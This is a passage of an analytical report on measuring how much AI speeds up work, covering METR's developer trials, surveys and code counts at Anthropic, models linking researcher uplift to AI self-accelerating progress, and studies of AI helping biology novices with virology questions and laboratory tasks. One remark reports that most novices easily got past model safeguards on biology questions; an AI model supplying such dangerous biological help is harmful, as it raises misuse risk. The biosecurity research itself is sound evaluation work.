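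METR considers the second trial's data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to join or continue. If these were the people who gained most from AI, the measured time saving is too small without them.

In METR's surveys, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the measured saving too small. If tasks like his made up a tenth of a developer's work, counted in hours without AI, and AI saved 6 per cent of the time on everything else, the overall saving would be about 14 per cent, but a trial without those tasks would measure only 6 per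 cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI. The lower rate probably worsened both kinds of selection and lowered the estimate further. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it cannot separate the two effects because pay and AI tools changed at the same time.

Some developers were less likely to complete a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. In the first trial, by comparison, developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it. Uneven dropout would probably also lower the measured time saving, because if people abandon the tasks that take longest without AI, the ones they finish make working without AI look faster than it is.

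Running agents in parallel also makes it unclear what counts as time spent on a task. A developer may start an agent on one job and work on an unrelated one while she waits. If she records the whole period for both jobs, AI looks slower than it is. If she records only the minutes spent giving instructions and checking results, she may leave out the time lost in switching between jobs, which makes AI look faster than it is. METR does not know the net effect of these errors.

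Some developers also reported that the quality of their work differed between tasks done with and without AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing only completion times would understate AI's benefit if developers wrote extra tests when using it, and overstate the benefit if they produced poorer code.

Task choice creates a similar problem outside the trial, because developers with agents take on different work. If AI turns a 20-hour job into a 2-hour one, it saves 18 hours only for someone who would otherwise have done the job without AI. Someone who would have skipped the job gains the value of the finished work, which may be much less than the value of 18 hours of their time. The time saved on given tasks (speed uplift) can therefore differ widely from the gain in the value of a person's total work (value uplift).

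METR concludes that selection probably biased its estimates of the effect downward, though it notes that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks. Chance could still have made the estimates too high, and both intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

The conclusion also assumes that people who refuse to work without AI save more time with it than others do. Most developers in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, so wanting to use AI doesn't prove that a developer is faster with it. One of the original developers told METR that he was torn about returning because "I really like using AI", but he might have felt the same about a tool that saved no time.

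Some evidence suggests that developers' expectations tracked real savings. TFD divided the second trial's tasks by the savings developers had forecast before learning whether they could use AI. The saving was 12 per cent on tasks where they expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. This fits the pattern in the first trial. However, TFD gives no confidence intervals and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference.

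TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, the largest being a time saving of 25 per cent, and then considered how missing data might change the overall result. If half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the sample, the overall saving would rise to about 20 per cent. TFD presents this as a deliberately generous illustration, not a best guess. It is still not an upper limit, because a job that AI shortens from 20 hours to 2 is a saving of 90 per cent, far above any of TFD's estimates.

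METR has described the results with different degrees of confidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models cause "material acceleration", but calls the trial's method unreliable. In its fuller account, METR says that developers probably gain more than they did in early 2025, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much more. METR relied partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that had been misleading in the first trial. The case for a real speed-up is reasonable, but it depends on the likely direction of the selection effects as well as on the measured times.

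### How much changed between the trials

The evidence that AI's effect changed between the trials is stronger than the evidence that AI saved time in the second one. The following calculation is this report's, not METR's, and uses METR's published figures for the first trial and for the returning developers.

The time ratio fell by about 31 per cent, from 1.19 in the first trial to 0.82 in the second.

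A 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide on the log scale, so the standard error is 0.079 for the first trial and 0.144 for the second. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of 0.079² + 0.144², or 0.164. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors from zero (z ≈ 2.3). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2 per cent of the time, and the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from roughly 5 to 50 per cent. The saving in the second trial, taken alone, has a z of only 1.4.

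The estimates are not independent, because the same ten people contributed to both. The comparison is also between all 16 original developers and the ten who returned. If AI had slowed those ten less than the others in the first trial, part of the apparent change already existed in early 2025. It would be better to compare the ten developers' own results across the two trials. The new recruits' ratio is 19 per cent lower than the first trial's, with a z of about 2.1, but all the developers and most of the projects were different.

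Other changes in the design could account for some of the fall. Developers using agents may have recorded their time differently, and they chose their tasks under different conditions. Withheld tasks and refusals probably made the fall look smaller than it was, while incomplete time records could have made it look larger. Even a perfectly measured change would not be due to the models alone, because the returning developers also had better software around the models and several more months to learn to use AI.

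The first trial's 19 per cent slowdown is therefore a poor estimate of how late-2025 tools affect speed, even for the same developers. The second trial does not provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

### A trial without a no-AI group

METR has since looked at other kinds of evidence, including surveys and records of coding sessions. It has also run a pilot experiment in which every participant had AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing AI model further.

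People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design avoids the main problems of the second trial, because nobody has to give up AI and participants cannot hold back the tasks on which it helps most. But it measures the advantage of one model over another, not of having AI over having none. The 1.8 would be the same whether Opus 4.6 itself saved people a lot of time or very little.

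The figure also depends on how progress slows over the course of the task. Programs usually become harder to speed up once people have found the easy improvements, so the last few hours may add little. A person with a slightly better model could then match the other group's final result hours earlier, even if both groups' programs ended up running at similar speeds. The pilot used only one task, so it cannot show how far the 1.8-fold difference extends to other AI research, let alone to maintaining a large open-source project. It is still good evidence that the choice of model can matter a great deal when everyone has AI, which neither of METR's earlier trials tested.

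## Coding and AI research in 2026: surveys, code counts and company estimates

When many developers became unwilling to work without AI, even for pay, researchers turned to methods that don't need a group working without it. They asked people how much AI helped, used records of coding sessions to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and counted how much code people produced. These methods are cheap and can cover a new model within weeks. But none measures what the same people would have achieved without AI, so each relies on an estimate or a comparison with earlier years.

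### What technical workers report

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without AI. METR also asked, in three ways, how much AI increased the value of their work to them, their team or their managers. One way was to ask how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

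Respondents also answered one of the value questions for other years. The median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

The survey's figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 is a reason for caution. METR was running its first developer trial at about that time, and the developers in it believed AI had made them about 1.25 times as fast, when they had actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The survey figure is close to that belief and far from the measurement. If people in 2026 overestimated AI's effect by the same factor, the true figure behind a reported 2 times would be about 1.3. The factor may well have changed, and the survey covered different people and a different outcome, but the measured effect could still be much smaller than a reported doubling.

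METR found other signs of exaggeration. Seven people gave answers of 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. Its own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, but they may have been correcting, or overcorrecting, for the bias that METR's trial had revealed. About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may also lean towards people with unusual views on AI.

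Surveys have generally produced larger estimates than experiments, but exaggeration may not explain the whole difference. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI agents could do much more on their own. The 26 per cent gain from the Copilot trials and the figure of 3 times from METR's survey differ in method, generation of AI and outcome. METR knows of only one study that collected both kinds of evidence from the same people on the same outcome, its own early-2025 trial of 16 developers. Newer models could not explain any of the gap between what developers believed and what was measured in that trial, but it provides only one estimate.

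The rise from 1.3 to 2 within METR's survey is at least based on the same question. But the 1.3 depends on how well people remember their work from a year earlier, and someone who thinks AI has improved a lot may assume that it helped less back then. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would avoid relying on memory.

### Task substitution

A person can work 3 times as fast with AI without producing 3 times the value, because AI changes which tasks she takes on. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends 10 per cent of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of her work, the week's output would have taken 3.9 weeks without it (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But she would never have built the website without AI, and it may not be worth much to her research.

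*Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) separates three measures that people often confuse. Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week equally between documents, which take her one hour each, and pull requests, which take five. She completes 20 documents and 4 pull requests. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. If she still divides her time equally, she completes 20 of each.

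| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks: the work she did before AI | 40 hours by hand, 24 with AI | 1.67 |
| Value of her week | √(20 × 4) = 8.9 before, √(20 × 20) = 20 after | 2.24 |
| New tasks: the work she does with AI | 120 hours by hand, 40 with AI | 3 |

The numbers are METR's, scaled up from a day to a week. The value row assumes her week is worth the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a large number of one is worth little without the other.

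*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows mathematically that the order of the three measures holds in general under some simplifying assumptions. Uplift on old tasks understates value because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made easier. Uplift on new tasks overstates value because it counts as savings the full effort of doing tasks by hand, even those that nobody would have done that way. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it easier.

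The ordering also depends on people knowing how much AI helps with each task and choosing their work accordingly. In METR's first trial, people were badly wrong about this. If people move their time to tasks where AI only seems to help, the gain in value could be smaller than the uplift on old tasks.

Task substitution complicates trials too. METR thinks the tasks in its two developer trials were probably between those developers did before AI and those they do now, since the developers chose them knowing that AI existed. Task substitution also affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude could raise productivity by roughly 17 per cent, using chats that covered about 11 per cent of work tasks and saved about 80 per cent of the time on them. METR doubts that the saving applies to all the work in those categories. For example, a person who translates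 one paragraph five times as fast with Claude is not necessarily five times as fast at every kind of translation in her job.

### Estimating time saved from work records

A researcher can look at what people did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken by hand, rather than asking them how much time they saved. METR tried this with 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, which it measured by counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

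The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 times for one person to about 13 times for another. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on uplift for three reasons. On 34 test cases, the language model usually estimated longer times than the staff did. It was also estimating for a generic engineer, whereas the staff specialise in their work and would have been faster. Finally, Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, were common. They made up about 47 per cent of the estimated hours in a sample of eight pull requests from one person.

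The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. If a researcher works 4 times as fast during four hours with Claude Code and then spends four hours in meetings, the day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI instead of 8, a speedup of 2.5 times for the whole day. The bounds are not strict because AI could save even more time on work outside Claude Code, though METR doubts that this was true of its staff.

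The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Parallel work is a plausible reason for the difference, but one unusual person out of seven cannot show that it caused it. If it did, trials in which developers do one task at a time would understate what AI can do for people who have learned to supervise several agents.

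Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent Codex. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted code change would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, the share of working days on which a core contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI rose from 2 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 8 per cent a year later, across 41 contributors.

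The estimates may be inaccurate. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, which is enough to move many days across the 24-hour line. The starting figure of 2 per cent also represents only two days out of 101. Most of the increase still appears to have come in 2026, because the share was about 1 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and 5 per cent in the next. Epoch AI, like METR, treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

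### Anthropic's figures for its own staff

AI companies can observe the people whose productivity matters most for AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported a survey of technical staff. They estimated how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x.

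Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, describes a March poll of 130 people from the company's research teams. The median respondent reported about 4 times as much output on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude Cadillac tasks, but METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys tend to think about the tasks they do now, which would raise their answers. Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4.

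Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the uplift is much lower. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive…* (2026), he complains that Anthropic had not made clear what it meant by productivity or how seriously it took the survey. He proposes a stricter definition of uplift, which is how many times faster all of a company's employees would have to work without AI for the company to be as well off as it is now. The speedup would apply to everything they do, including thinking and meetings. By this definition, Greenblatt's low-confidence guess for Anthropic was about 1.55 times.

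Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged 8 times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as they did before coding agents. By May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic gives the baseline as 2024 in one place and as 2021 to 2025 in another. Output was flat until the end of 2024 and then began to rise, so if the baseline does include 2025, the increase since 2024 is somewhat larger than 8 times.

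Anthropic says the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. The figure also includes work that would not have happened otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. That is an enormous uplift on new tasks, but Anthropic's benefit is having fewer errors, which may be worth far less than four years of an engineer's time.

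### Kwa's model: from code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what 8 times as much code implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total effective output. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so the answer should be less than 8. Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

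Y = C^b × N^(1−b)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else a researcher does, and b is the share of time that went on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, the new output is (M × C)^b × N^(1−b), which is M^b times the old output. Researcher uplift, U, is therefore:

U = M^b

If M = 8 and a researcher originally spent half their time on coding (b = 0.5), the uplift U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The value of b is a guess, roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable. With b = 0.3, U is 1.9, and with b = 0.7, it is 4.3.

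Extra code may be useless if researchers have no time to think about the results. The Cobb-Douglas formula doesn't allow for such a hard limit, so Kwa also tried a more general formula in which coding and other work can complement or replace each other to different degrees. The uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of settings.

This is because the amount of code people write is evidence of how useful it is. If other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would spend the time they saved on that work instead of writing more code. If they had been spending half their time on coding, they could at most double their other work, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore suggests that the extra code is worth writing. The result is so stable partly by luck, because this setting has the least effect when code output rises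 by a factor of about 7.4.

This reasoning assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code in 2026 is worth as much as a line in 2024. Kwa considers several ways the second assumption could fail. One is that AI may speed up low-stakes code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When he allows for this, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa compares the code that ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial wrote with and without AI. They wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it, and he takes 1.83 as a rough central figure. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much real code. Combined with the allowance for low-stakes code, this lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

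Some of the extra code may be barely useful even if it is concise. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's whole statistical method for one check. AI might make such work more than 20 times faster, but the code might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, thinks these corrections could defeat the argument. He estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5 times if AI is 1.5 times as wordy and about half the code has very little value.

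The table applies the simple formula, with b = 0.5, to these cases.

| Assumption | Real increase in code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|
| New code is as good as old code | 8 | 2.8 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Rush's figures for wordy and low-value code | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| New code is as good as old code, and AI speeds up other work by 1.3 times | 8 | 3.2 |

In this formula, uplift exceeds 2 only if real code output has more than quadrupled. Kwa thinks it probably has, and his central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. He points out that code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. Unless newer models write much wordier code, which Kwa doubts from what he has heard, wordiness cannot explain most of that rise. This is a reasonable reply about wordiness, but it does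 not address barely useful code, which people have more reason to produce as coding takes less effort.

Kwa notes that coding may also have become more fun, so people do more of it than is good for their research. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by randomly sampling code merged before and after coding agents arrived, and having engineers judge how valuable each change was.

### From research output to AI progress

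A company whose researchers get twice as much done does not necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Many research ideas need large experiments, which take computing power, and a faster programmer still has to wait for the results. Other human work can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic reports that code review already has, because people now produce so much code.

The size of this effect matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of AI progress as a threshold for serious risk. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimates that the reported uplift of about 4 times makes overall progress less than twice as fast. It says that doubling the pace would take about ten times the observed uplift, so around 40 times.

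Kwa arrives at a far lower number by using a formula from Greenblatt:

speed of AI research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power for experiments)^0.45

With computing power held fixed, research doubles in speed when uplift reaches 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times. Anthropic has not published its formula, but if the formula has the same form, Anthropic's statement implies that 40^a = 2, which gives an exponent a of about 0.19, much smaller than 0.55.

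The two figures refer to slightly different doublings. Kwa's 3.5 is for doubling the speed of research and development. Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly speed up. To double overall progress, work on algorithms would have to go 2.5 times as fast (⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2), which requires an uplift of about 5.3 times. Greenblatt adds that the required uplift seems to be around 8 times in a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic's 40 times is also for doubling overall progress, the exponent it implies rises to about 0.25.

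| Exponent on researcher uplift | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | about 40 | about 125 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 39 |
| 0.3 (low end of what Greenblatt finds plausible) | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 (high end of what Greenblatt finds plausible) | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Part of the disagreement may come from what "uplift" means. Greenblatt suggests that Anthropic's 40 may only be a number on its survey's scale, with no clear connection to how much faster people work. If the true uplift was 1.55 times when staff reported 4, ten times the observed uplift would be 15.5. The implied exponent would then be about 0.25, or 0.33 with the allowance for training runs, which is within Greenblatt's range.

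Greenblatt and Anthropic may also treat diminishing returns differently. Greenblatt's formula describes the pace of research at a given moment and doesn't account for improvements getting harder to find. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns in explaining why doubling productivity would not double the rate of progress. If Anthropic included them in its estimate, it would need more uplift for the same sustained acceleration.

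### What evidence would decide between the exponents

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which a company gave randomly chosen teams 10 per cent more computing power and compared their output with that of other teams. In Greenblatt's formula, the exponents on researchers and computing power add up to 1, so an estimate of one gives the other. If output rose by about 8 per cent, the exponent on researchers would be near 0.2, whereas a rise of a little over 4 per cent would support Greenblatt's figure of 0.55. Research output would be hard to measure, however, because a few important results can outweigh everything else the teams produce.

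Trends in the models' abilities are easier to observe, but it is harder to tell what caused them. Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, using a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. With Mythos Preview, the score began rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the trend. AI speeding up its own development could explain the change, but Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains came from human research without significant help from AI. It says it cannot publish the details that would show this.

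A faster trend can have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents were widely used. It links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to more emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Anthropic also argued that any acceleration behind Mythos Preview would be due to the earlier models that helped build it, and so would not be evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thinks this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one. He is right, but his point does not affect Anthropic's claim that AI did not cause the change.

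Later evidence from Anthropic shows no further acceleration of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places that model above the old trend by about the same margin as other recent models of its class. Anthropic now thinks Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and not the start of a steeper trend. Its mid-August risk report said AI had made internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns…* (2026). The September card also finds no sustained doubling due to AI, but it says Anthropic is less confident of this than before, partly because of early signs of acceleration. It adds that the company's indicators would be slow to pick up a recent change. Outsiders cannot check many of those indicators because Anthropic removed them from the public version of the report.

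Tests of Mythos 5.1 working alone suggest why research has not sped up as much as coding. METR found the model especially strong in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where progress is easy to measure, but below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

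The absence of a doubling is compatible with either exponent. If researcher uplift at Anthropic is about 2.5 times, as Kwa estimates, Greenblatt's figures imply that AI makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, while an exponent of 0.19 implies 1.2 times. A difference that small would be hard to detect while computing power and staff numbers are also growing. At an uplift of 6 times, the predictions would be 2.1 and 1.4 times, so the next few generations of models could allow a much better test if someone measures uplift properly by then.

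## Novices with mid-2025 models: biology questions and laboratory work

The choice of task can change an uplift result as much as the choice of model. In 2025, two teams gave biology novices nearly the same AI models. In one study, novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and slightly fewer completed the main sequence of tasks with AI than without it.

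Both studies addressed a gap in the evidence. Models were already beating specialists on biology tests, but it was unclear whether they could help novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, as Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026).

### Answering questions on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study used eight sets of tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions, such as what had gone wrong in a virology experiment. Others were programming problems, such as controlling a simulated laboratory robot. The longest was a virology design problem that took up to 13 hours.

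People working with AI could use several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. People working without AI used ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio too. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, so at 5 per cent accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18 per cent accuracy, which fits the reported rise. Accuracy itself therefore rose about 3.5-fold, and the same conversion gives an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times.

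Scores were low partly because the marking was strict. On three of the question sets, an answer counted as correct only if it picked out every true statement in a list. On one of these, a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it.

Experts without AI scored 22 and 31 per cent on those two tests. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The exception was a test of molecular biology techniques, on which the novices scored 25 per cent and the experts 33. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead, but it was not enough by itself, since novices without AI had just as long and did much worse than the experts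 on the virology and pathogen tests.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49 per cent, almost twice as much as novices with AI. But novices with AI matched the average model on the pathogen test, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, they scored 28 per cent while the best model alone scored 21 per cent. In general, though, novices failed to get answers that the models were able to give. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Someone who knows little biology can easily reject a right answer or choose the wrong one of two.

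Assignment to AI was only partly random. Ten people without a science background answered the multiple-choice and short written questions, alternating between working with AI and working without it. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on the programming and design problems, usually one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Alternating makes it possible to compare each person's results with and without AI, but people who know which condition comes next can pace themselves or choose their tasks accordingly. The results on six of the eight sets come from only ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than ordinary beginners.

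These weaknesses make the size of the effect uncertain, but they probably don't explain most of the effect. The models could answer many of the questions unaided, so a novice could improve a lot just by pasting in a question and copying the reply.

Safeguards seem to have done little to prevent this. About 90 per cent of the participants with AI gave no indication of trouble getting past them. In RAND's trial with 2023 chatbots, by contrast, many users went back to web search because the chatbots refused their requests.

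### Writing a laboratory protocol

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, describes a study in which non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) for recovering a virus. People using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). A protocol counted as infeasible if it lacked something essential.

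When AI multiplies the odds of success by 4.7, the increase in likelihood depends on how many people succeed without it. If 10 per cent do, the figure rises to 34 per cent, which is 3.4 times as likely. If half do, it rises to 82 per cent, or 1.6 times as likely. The odds ratio is easy to misread as "almost five times as likely", and the institute does not give the success rates that readers would need to work out the actual increase.

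The effect is large either way, and writing a protocol is closer to real work than answering multiple-choice questions. The institute also had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that its scoring made sense. But a person who can produce a workable protocol with AI may still be unable to follow it.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest trial of whether novices can do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI and the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour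 sessions between late June and late August 2025.

There were five tasks:

- micropipetting, or measuring out tiny volumes of liquid
- cell culture, or keeping human cells alive and growing
- molecular cloning, or assembling pieces of DNA
- virus production, using a harmless virus
- RNA quantification, or measuring the amount of a particular genetic molecule

The core sequence consisted of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, a safe stand-in for the skills involved in building a virus from its genetic code. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as many times as they liked.

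The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including most of the main ones in Zhang and colleagues' study. They could also use GPT-5 in the last two weeks. None of the models had the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. All participants took a four-hour course on using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had AI.

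| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three tasks) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

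The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences in the table is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit from AI but not harm. The more common two-sided test would give a p-value roughly twice as large.

AI may have helped people succeed at cell culture sooner as well as more often. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI saved six days on average, with an interval from one to eleven days. AI did not clearly save time on the core sequence or the other tasks after micropipetting.

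The trial was easier than making a virus from scratch because participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and did the core tasks as separate exercises rather than as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people could carry out a real project. The comparison between the groups is more useful, because both worked under the same conditions.

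### Too few people finished

Only four people in one group and five in the other completed the core sequence. This floor effect made even a substantial benefit from AI hard to detect.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the sequence. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. At the internet group's actual rate, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

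The number of people who completed the whole sequence also depended on whether the same people happened to succeed at different tasks. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus and 12 completed the cloning, but only four completed the whole sequence. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, 14 completed the cloning and five completed the sequence. If two more of the AI group's successes had overlapped, slightly more people would have completed the sequence in the AI group than in the internet group.

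The trial rules out a large increase in the share of novices who finish. The share was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. An increase of 20 points, about what the team had planned for, is well outside that interval. The trial doesn't rule out a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, because that is an increase of only 6.6 points.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

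Hong and colleagues pre-registered the trial by publicly recording the main outcome and how they would test it before collecting the data. This stops researchers from trying many outcomes and presenting the most impressive as if it had been the main one from the start. The main outcome was completion of the core sequence, and the secondary outcomes were success at the individual tasks.

The team later made some changes, such as lowering the pass mark for virus production after the trial had ended, because the original target was too demanding given the amount of material it had supplied. The researchers decided on the new mark before finding out who had AI, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

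One planned analysis does show a significant benefit for cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without it (p = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out or missed sessions can undo some of the balance that randomisation created, if AI affected who kept coming. The team also tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction that OpenAI used in its biology trial would have required a p-value below 0.0125. This is decent evidence that AI helped with cell culture, but weaker than Hong and colleagues suggest when they write that AI "did improve" performance.

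To get more information out of a trial with so few finishers, Hong and colleagues built a post-hoc statistical model (one designed after seeing the data) that combined the results of all five tasks. The model allows AI to have a different effect on each task but assumes that the effects are related, so results from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also allows for differences in skill between participants.

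According to this model, AI makes success at a "typical" task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that range. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86 per cent. For the core sequence, the estimated ratio is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

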